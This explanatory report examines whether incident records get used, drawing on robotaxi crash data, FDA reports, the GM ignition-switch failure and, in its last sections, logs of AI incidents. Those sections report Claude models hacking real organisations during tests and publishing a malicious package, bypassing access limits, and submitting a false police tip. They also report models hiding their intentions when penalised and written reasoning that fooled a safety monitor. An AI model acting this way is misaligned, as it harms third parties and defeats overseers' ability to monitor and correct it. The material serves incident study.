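Serious crashes are the easiest to compare because human drivers rarely hide them. Minor crashes are harder to compare because until 2025 the order required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Favarò and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, used California's raw reports and found that automated cars went 42,017 miles between crashes, compared with about 500,000 for ordinary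 cars, which makes their crash rate 12 times as high. But another 2017 study, which left out crashes too minor for police to hear about, found that Google's cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shares an author with that other study and repeats the exercise on a larger scale. It began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving left 736.

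The three researchers then read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

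The IIHS figures also show how much the result depends on that judgement.

| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

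The top row unfairly compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police. But the range is wide enough that someone could use the same federal data to argue that Waymo's cars are much more dangerous than human drivers or much safer.

Waymo would match the human crash rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes belonged in the comparison, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they excluded as too minor did involve the police. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

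The size of Waymo's advantage is less certain than its direction. Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. That suggests Waymo drove more on slow streets, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for it. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. An empty car has no passengers to hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better.

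The result also doesn't show how safe other companies' systems are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco because California's utilities regulator had collected mileage from both. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise had considerably more. The raw federal totals would suggest the opposite ranking, since Waymo had 488 crashes in the IIHS sample and Cruise had 141.

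### What researchers can learn without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in an automated fleet with the mix in a national sample of human crashes, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 19% and 56% as large, depending on which crashes Jang counted. Among the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind.

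However, if other drivers rear-ended robotaxis more often, single-vehicle crashes would make up a smaller share of all crashes without becoming any rarer. Jang acknowledges that the method cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

The study also documents problems in how companies fill in the federal form:

- Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. A researcher who selects only reports with no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
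- In 791 crashes a tow truck removed only the automated car, and in 159 it removed the other vehicle. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity.
- Jang used a language model to read the written accounts. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing of events.

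### California's disengagement reports

For years California also required companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement, meaning that the system detected a failure and handed over control or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The companies reported their test mileage too, so anyone could calculate a rate, which seemed easier to interpret. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

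The definition was weak because it required someone to decide whether the takeover was necessary for safety. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver grabs the wheel, one company might replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have left enough room, and not report the takeover. Another company might report every takeover and look worse even if its cars drive better.

A company could also improve its disengagement rate by testing on quiet suburban roads or, more dangerously, by encouraging its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued publicly in 2020 that the figures did not show whether a company's cars were ready for commercial service. Human driving has no equivalent of a disengagement, so there was no human rate to compare the figures with. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, companies did not have to report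 disengagements once they were operating under a deployment permit. The reports therefore left out the commercial robotaxi services.

In April 2026 the department adopted the rules that it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It had proposed replacing disengagements with measures that would give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck, among these measures. Companies would also report the notices that police issue when an automated car breaks a traffic law.

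These measures should leave companies less room for interpretation. A sensor can detect braking above a set force, and a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance would count even if it hit nothing. But a low rate of hard braking will not always be a good sign, because a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road. Regulators will need to know why cars braked as well as how often.

### Why device reports miss algorithm errors

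The FDA's reports on medical devices are older and cover far more products. A manufacturer must tell the agency, usually within 30 days, if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Most of the reports are public. The FDA warns against calculating event rates from them, because many events go unreported and the database does not show how often anyone uses each device.

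Incident reporting works best when a device visibly breaks. If an infusion pump stops or a wire snaps, someone notices and can describe the fault. An AI program that looks for tumours in scans can miss one while every component works normally. If the doctor also reads the scan as clear, the patient might learn of the tumour a year later. The doctor may have no reason to suspect the program, and the manufacturer may never hear about the case.

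Even a complete set of incident reports might not reveal a fault. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours in the hospitals that tested it, but 15% in a hospital with different scanners. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, that hospital would have 150 misses instead of 100. No single miss would look unusual, because the program was expected to miss some tumours. Only the miss rate would show the problem, and calculating it requires the number of patients with tumours whose scans the program read.

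Handley and colleagues found that many FDA reports on AI-enabled devices contained too little information to tell whether the AI had contributed to the event. Babic and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the reporting system is poorly suited to judging whether such devices are safe.

### What a useful report needs

Four features explain why the Waymo comparisons worked and the others mostly did not.

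| Reports | Clear trigger | Exposure data | Comparable human figures | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, Waymo | Yes | Yes, because Waymo volunteers its mileage | Yes, after researchers remove minor crashes | Yes, with some text withheld |
| Federal order, Level 2 cars | Yes, but the manufacturer may not learn of the crash | No | Not without mileage | Yes, with some text withheld |
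| California disengagements | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| FDA device reports | For breakdowns, but often not for algorithm errors | No | No | Mostly |

Public access was the easiest to achieve, but it was not enough by itself. The Waymo row also depends on the company choosing to publish its mileage and several researchers being willing to read hundreds of crash accounts, neither of which the law ensured.

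Neither is a dependable basis for supervising a growing industry. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says the current system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes at Level 3 and above, more than three times as many as the IIHS researchers sorted from a three-and-a-half-year period. Software could do some of the reading, but Jang's language model classified crash types correctly only 74% of the time.

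Teoh and colleagues suggest changes that would make reading the written accounts mostly unnecessary. Companies would report their mileage by month and location, and say how much of it was driverless. They would describe injuries and types of crash with the codes police databases already use, and could no longer withhold an entire written account. NHTSA would mark one record as the main one for each crash. The $1,000 damage threshold the agency introduced in 2025 already brings the reports closer to what human drivers must tell the police.

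In May 2026, two months before the IIHS study appeared, NHTSA considered 14 public comments on extending the order. Most supported the extension and proposed changes, but the agency left the order unchanged. Companies still don't have to report how far their cars have driven.

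## When does record-keeping become an end in itself?

From 2003 to 2014, NHTSA received thousands of complaints and reports about cars that General Motors (GM) later recalled for a faulty ignition switch. Some described the fault exactly, yet NHTSA never investigated the switch. This is the best-documented example of box-ticking compliance, in which people keep records to satisfy a rule and nobody uses them to find or reduce harm.

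Two other supposed examples are less clear. American and British regulators have fined banks heavily for missing or faulty records, mostly without showing that the gaps hid any wrongdoing. But if regulators had to prove hidden wrongdoing first, firms could escape punishment by losing the evidence. In New York, researchers found few of the audits that a law on hiring algorithms requires, but could not tell how many employers had broken the law.

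### Three theories of empty compliance

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls are meant to improve. Organisations then arrange their work to leave a trail that auditors can check. If Power is right, we would expect inspectors to check mostly that records exist and are in order, and scandals to lead to demands for more records.

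*Regulating Aged Care* (2007), a study of nursing home inspection by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, describes ritualism, in which people keep up the methods of regulation but lose sight of its purpose. A home might write a fall-prevention plan for each resident, and an inspector might approve the plans, while residents fall as often as before. The theory predicts that alarming information will pass through all the required steps without anyone acting on it.

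In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague, so employers wrote policies and set up complaints offices, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment whether or not they worked. Other vague laws should also lead firms to decide for themselves what the law requires, and officials to accept their version.

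### Fines for missing messages

American brokers must keep their staff's business messages, but many bankers and traders used WhatsApp or personal texts that their firms did not save. According to Finance Magnates, the crackdown on this began in December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million, and 16 firms paid $1.1 billion in 2022. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* reports the SEC's own count of 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 financial year, an average of about $24 million per action. The messages are not algorithmic logs, but the cases show how a regulator behaves when it punishes firms for failing to keep records.

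The SEC typically charged these firms with failing to keep messages and supervise staff, not with a fraud that the messages had concealed. It came closest to alleging further harm in cases like JPMorgan's, where the bank admitted that the missing messages had deprived SEC staff of evidence in other investigations. The SEC has not published a count of such cases.

Under Paul Atkins, the SEC has turned against its record-keeping campaign. ThinkAdvisor's *6 must know tips for compliant texting* (2025) quotes Atkins saying that some record-keeping cases used resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm". By October 2025 fines had become much less frequent. The SEC's 2026 release on its enforcement results also criticised the earlier cases. However, Holland & Knight (2025) report that the SEC refused to reopen old settlements for firms that wanted the milder terms of later ones.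 Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the new policy as "quality over quantity". The change reflects the new leadership's priorities and is not evidence of whether the missing messages would have exposed anything.

Britain's FCA has imposed similar fines for faulty trade reports.

| Firm | Year | Fine | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 2017 | £34.5 million | Failed to report 68.5 million derivatives trades over two years |
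| UBS | 2019 | £27.6 million | Made 135.8 million reporting errors over nine and a half years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2019 | £34.3 million | Made errors affecting 220.2 million reports over almost ten years |

The fines averaged between 16p and 50p per faulty or missing report. The FCA argued that bad data could hide market abuse, but its announcements did not identify any abuse that these errors had hidden.

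The best defence of such fines is that a deterrent has to protect records before anyone knows which ones will matter. Suppose a bank's messages would prove misconduct that carries a $50 million penalty. If regulators could punish missing messages only after proving what they contained, the bank could delete them and pay nothing. Even if it were fined $24 million for deleting them, the average SEC penalty, it would still save money. This is an argument for large fines as well as for fines without proof of harm.

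Saved messages have been useful. When American, British and Swiss regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion in 2014 over attempts to manipulate currency prices, they quoted traders' chat messages at length. But the deterrence argument doesn't show which records are worth keeping, or that regulators will read them. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the crackdown improved firms' record-keeping. Power would point out that this measures the success of a record-keeping rule by the amount of record-keeping. A stronger defence would show how often the extra messages helped the SEC solve a case.

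### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in several small GM cars turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, cut the power assistance for steering and brakes, and disabled the air bags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the air bags from opening. Its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

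The event data recorder in the Chevrolet Cobalt recorded whether the ignition was on. The Saturn Ion had the same ignition switch, but its recorder could not save anything after the car lost power, so it did not help explain two fatal crashes in 2004. No law required either recorder, and Part 563, the American rule on event data recorders, does not list ignition position among its data items.

Wisconsin state trooper Keith Young linked the Cobalt's ignition switch to its air bag failure after one of the cars hit some trees in October 2006, killing two teenagers. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Young found the switch in the accessory position and the air bags undeployed. He then searched the complaints on NHTSA's website and found five about Cobalts stalling on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key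 chain. He also found a bulletin in which GM had described the problem to its dealers. His February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably slipped before the crash and disabled the air bags.

GM and NHTSA held this evidence, and more like it, for years. The dates below come from the statement of facts GM accepted in its 2015 settlement with the Department of Justice, and from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit of NHTSA, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015).

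| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | A Cobalt's recorder shows "accessory" in a crash that killed a 16-year-old driver. | NHTSA investigates the crash but not the switch. |
| April 2007 | Indiana University researchers, investigating the Wisconsin crash for NHTSA, also point to the switch. | The office that looks for defects does not review their report. |
| June 2007 | GM sends NHTSA a file containing Young's report and the car's recorder data. | Two employees read the file and miss the connection. |
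| May 2009 | A GM supplier reports that the power was off at one point during another fatal crash. | GM does not order a recall. |
| July 2011 | A GM engineer shows colleagues that the ignition was off or in accessory in many of these crashes. | GM assigns an investigator, who makes little progress in six months. |
| 2012 and 2013 | GM sends NHTSA 13 reports that may relate to the switch. | NHTSA staff read one. |

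The recorder data alone did not prove the cause. The supplier had offered two explanations for the 2008 crash, and some GM staff suspected that an electrical fault was producing false readings. In March 2012, years into the investigation, engineers went to a salvage yard to find out. They noticed that a Cobalt's key turned with little effort and sent someone to buy fish scales to measure the force. By the next day, one of them had identified the switch as a probable cause.

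Better instruments confirmed the result in May 2012. GM did not tell NHTSA until February 2014.

### Why nobody acted

The two organisations failed for different reasons. NHTSA relied mainly on complaints from drivers and received about 330 a day. One employee sorted them all while spending roughly half the day on other work. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 44 seconds for each complaint. The employee passed on about one in ten, and four of the eight specialists who received these admitted they did not consistently search for similar complaints.

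Manufacturers also had to send NHTSA early warning reports about deaths, injuries and possible defects. They sorted faults into 24 broad categories, none specific to ignition switches, although an average car may have more than 15,000 parts. GM filed one report about the switch under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical", and its bulletin to dealers under "Steering". For the Wisconsin crash, it indicated that none of the listed parts was involved. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that GM listed the part as "Unknown" after another driver, Brooke Melton, died in 2010. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check their reports but had never done so, and the director of its defects office told auditors that it relied on the "honor system".

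In 2012 GM began sending most documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's screening software could not open. Staff did not discover the problem for well over a year, until after the recall. It was the main reason they had read only one of the 13 reports from 2012 and 2013.

Even staff who read the right file misunderstood it. The air bag specialist who reviewed the Wisconsin crash noted that the ignition had been in the accessory position, but blamed the air bags' failure on the delay between the car's first and last impacts. In November 2007 a panel decided not to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, and did not record why. A senior official wanted to pursue the issue, and NHTSA assigned an employee to monitor it, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over. According to the National Law Review (2015), NHTSA's own review identified the agency's poor understanding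 of how the car's systems interacted as a key failing.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) likewise concluded that the agency had enough information by 2007 to identify a possible defect. The committee's Republican staff wrote the report during a Democratic administration, but the inspector general's later audit supports its conclusion.

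GM's engineers also failed to connect their records. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to explain the delay, told senators that the engineers studying the switch in 2004 and 2005 had not realised that turning the key to accessory would disable the air bags. They therefore treated stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth its cost. His testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), also describes how GM staff neglected information in the company's own databases. NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'* quotes Valukas's finding that GM learned of Young's report only during its 2014 internal inquiry, although the report had been in GM's files since 2007 and GM had sent a copy to its regulator.

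One of GM's records was also misleading. In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. Investigators later saw that air bags failed mainly in older Cobalts and couldn't understand why, because the part number suggested that every car had the same switch. In 2013 an expert working for Melton's family discovered the change by comparing X-rays of an old switch and a new one.

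Some of what GM did was concealment rather than ritual. In 2005 a manager kept the word "stall" out of a dealer bulletin so that it would not attract NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched the bulletins for "stall" would not have found it, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it offered. From spring 2012, some GM staff knew that the defect could kill and kept it out of the normal recall process while they prepared their answers. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas's conclusion that GM engineers did not accept the correct explanation until January 2014. The facts GM later admitted to prosecutors show that some employees knew almost two years earlier, when the records had already provided the answer and GM was hiding it.

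NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. Several involved more procedures and paperwork, as Power would predict. Others were meant to make the data usable, through staff training and tests of whether the agency's statistical methods found real defects. NHTSA also said its crash investigators would attend every meeting on whether to open a defect investigation.

### New York's hiring audits

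New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law requires audits rather than logs, but it shows what can happen when firms decide for themselves whether a duty to create evidence applies to them.

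An auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 used covered software, but only 6% if 300 did. The city had no public list of employers using these tools.

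This result fits only half of Edelman's theory. Employers interpreted a vague law for themselves, but most did not produce even the outward signs of compliance. *New Research*, published by Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, concluded that job seekers, the intended readers, could not be expected to find or use the audits that did exist.

Enforcement did little to clear up the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found its checks on employers inaccurate. Because the city had no reliable way to identify which employers the law covered, it could not tell whether an employer without an audit had needed one.

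### How to recognise an idle record

Most flight recorders never feature in a crash inquiry, but they still serve a purpose because investigators reliably open them when an aircraft crashes. Record-keeping should be judged by whether anyone consults the records when they could answer an important question. In GM's case, the same question kept arising after crashes while the answer sat in the files.

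Trooper Young succeeded with much less data than GM or NHTSA had. Young had a particular crash to explain, which was a reason to search the complaints for a particular fault. Young also understood that air bags might not deploy when a car's ignition was in accessory. The lawyers who later exposed the changed switch also had a specific death to explain. NHTSA's screeners were looking for trends across thousands of complaints, with little training and few ways to link one file to another. Similarly, nobody at Knight Capital had the job of interpreting the 97 emails that went unread.

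Reading a record is not enough if the reader can drop a warning without giving a reason. NHTSA's panel did this in 2007, and so did the two employees who reviewed a second Cobalt crash investigation in 2010 and did not report their findings. If the panel had written down its belief that the air bags were not supposed to open in those crashes, an engineer could have corrected the mistake.

Regulators could look for unused records before a disaster exposes them. One sign is that nobody notices when the data becomes unreadable, as with NHTSA's Word files. UBS's nine years of faulty reports may be another, although the errors could also have been hard to detect from outside. An agency could plant a few test reports that describe a known defect and count how many its staff find. It could also log who opens each type of record and, after every serious accident, check whether its files already contained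 evidence of the cause. The public would learn more about a system such as the Consolidated Audit Trail from these measures than from its cost or the number of events it stores.

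## Have logs explained incidents involving AI systems?

Logs have let AI companies reconstruct several incidents from 2026 almost action by action, and the companies then changed how they test and monitor their models. The logs have been much less useful for explaining why a model acted as it did. Developers kept nearly all of these logs voluntarily and mostly decided who else could read them. Some went unread for months, like the crash files at General Motors and NHTSA.

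### What an AI log contains

A language model produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in repeated steps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using such a system. If someone asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking and it cancels the wrong one, any record of that use is a log.

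| Part of the log | Possible entry | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The developer's standing instructions and the request "Cancel my Leeds hotel" | Whether the request was ambiguous |
| Tool outputs | The hotel site's list of two Leeds bookings | What information the agent had |
| Written reasoning | "She probably means the earlier one." | Where the choice may have gone wrong |
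| Tool calls | A command to cancel booking 4471 | What the agent did |
| Metadata | The time, session number and model version | Which version to test afterwards |

An agent also includes ordinary software that filters text and passes commands to tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging each of these components separately. If a filter had deleted the second booking from the list before the model received it, only the filter's log would show the deletion.

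They also want developers to keep the settings needed to rerun the system and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, investigators may need access to the model itself. Developers can't collect some evidence, such as the settings of a user's own browser. Existing public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

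### Why written reasoning is weaker than a sensor reading

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is weaker evidence of causes than a flight recorder's sensor data. The angle-of-attack reading on Lion Air flight 610 was wrong, but it still explained the nose-down commands because MCAS used it. A model's written reasoning is output from the system under investigation, and it may leave out whatever determined the result.

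In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. The researchers knew the real cause only because they had set up the pattern themselves.

Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI experiment which found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide its intentions. A developer that trains a model to write more acceptable reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. The reasoning is still worth keeping, because the model reads it while working and sometimes states a plan outright in it, but an investigator should check it against the model's actions.

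### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

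According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the three organisations had not noticed the hacks. The earliest incident was in April, so the evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had agreed to investigate independently but had not yet reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found no other incidents as serious.

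Researchers could reconstruct the incidents in detail from the transcripts. One run, by the model Claude Mythos 5, contained almost 1,900 numbered actions. Researchers could establish when the model reached the internet, that it published a malicious software package, and that 15 outside machines installed the package. They could also compare models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real.

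Explaining this conduct was harder. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed this. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have relied on the models' own statements. By then its researchers had run several tests on Mythos 5:

- They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.
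- They restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, after adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns.
- They added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet. The model then stopped trying to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

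The second test is the most informative because it changes what the model wrote about its situation without changing what it did. It resembles Mahale's method of rerunning one step of a decision, but is less exact because the researchers did not replay the whole run and another model had to imitate the replies of outside systems.

Anthropic concluded from these tests that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it was reckless. It is still unclear whether the model in some sense knew that the systems were real. Its answers to follow-up questions depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in one set of questions and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as private. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

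The written reasoning also misled software that Anthropic uses to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The software flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when researchers removed it. A person reading the log from start to finish could make the same mistake.

Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training, but its development records suggested a contributing cause that the incident transcripts alone could not have revealed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees had found more usable. That version had skipped some exercises in respecting limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible. A later comparison linked more training of this kind to less biased reasoning, and Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

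Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes in August, including live monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, tests modelled on the incidents, and stricter requirements for outside partners. The simplest fix was to isolate the tests from the internet, which required only discovering that they were connected. Anthropic said isolating them would have prevented all four incidents.

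### The false murder tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases. Claude had worked around access restrictions and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but outsiders would find this hard to check because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

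Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Officers then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

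Two organisations therefore held a record of the false tip for more than two months without acting on it. The police had no reason to examine a message in a spam folder. Anthropic had the transcript, but its summer searches focused on break-ins, and a model submitting a web form looks much like ordinary browsing.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. This describes a pattern without explaining it. In Philadelphia the instructions were probably part of the cause, because the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, which was likely to lead eventually to a submission to a real organisation. Anthropic said it was adjusting its training, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut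 off live web access for internal evaluations.

### Chat histories in court

Lawsuits against OpenAI have brought users' ChatGPT conversations before the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in California after finding months of conversations on his phone. According to their complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did not intervene.

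OpenAI denied responsibility. It said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

Both sides' counts could be accurate, since they measure different things in the same conversations. The transcripts show what Adam and the chatbot wrote, and in what order. Like an infusion pump's log, they leave out most of what was happening to the person, and they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. Records could answer the narrower question of what OpenAI's software detected in the flagged messages and what the company did next, but the family could not find that information on his phone.

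Other plaintiffs have fewer logs to rely on. In August 2025 Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI based on conversations the son had posted online, and said the company had refused to provide the rest.

The main dispute over how long to keep chats arose from a copyright case. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations users had erased. OpenAI normally removes erased chats within 30 days. It objected that the order invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A higher judge upheld the order, but OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

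The order was meant to preserve evidence of copying, but safety records involve the same tradeoff. Deleting chats can destroy evidence, but keeping them all exposes people's medical, legal and family problems. Replacing names with codes, as the Consolidated Audit Trail can do for customers, may not protect chat users, because they may reveal who they are in any sentence of a conversation.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer when someone opens an investigation or the use is riskier, such as financial decisions. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. If it had applied the 30-day limit to its own test transcripts, it would have deleted the evidence of the April break-in before anyone looked for it. Some approved business customers have agreements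 that the developer will store nothing, so an investigator would depend on whatever the customer had kept.

### Which outsiders have seen the logs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had direct access in one case because it ran the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since ended. It published its report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's analysis, so the developer did not control when the public found out.

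METR needed Anthropic's agreement, and the contract gave it an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. Even with such access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material.

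Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August asking for the logs of the break-ins. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them or said whether anyone had collected or reviewed the test environments' network logs. Those logs would show which outside systems a model contacted, regardless of what it wrote about them. The letter also cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May but nobody escalated it. A week after the second letter, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but not those from the other incidents.

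Other authorities have received summaries. Anthropic says it briefed the White House on the October cases and notified each government agency involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers customers who tried to use Claude for crime and other malicious purposes, says the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, but it has not announced obtaining logs of any of these incidents.

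## What do AI logging laws require, and would those logs be usable?

The EU's AI Act will require logs from AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, but not before December 2027. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models require incident reports and safety documents instead of logs. If earlier records are a guide, the European logs will often help an authority reconstruct what a system did. They will be less useful to someone who wants to know why a system turned them down, because the Act lets suppliers decide most of what is logged and lets firms delete logs after six months.

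### From recording to reporting

The Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system, the duties follow this order:

1. Under Article 12, the provider builds the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life.
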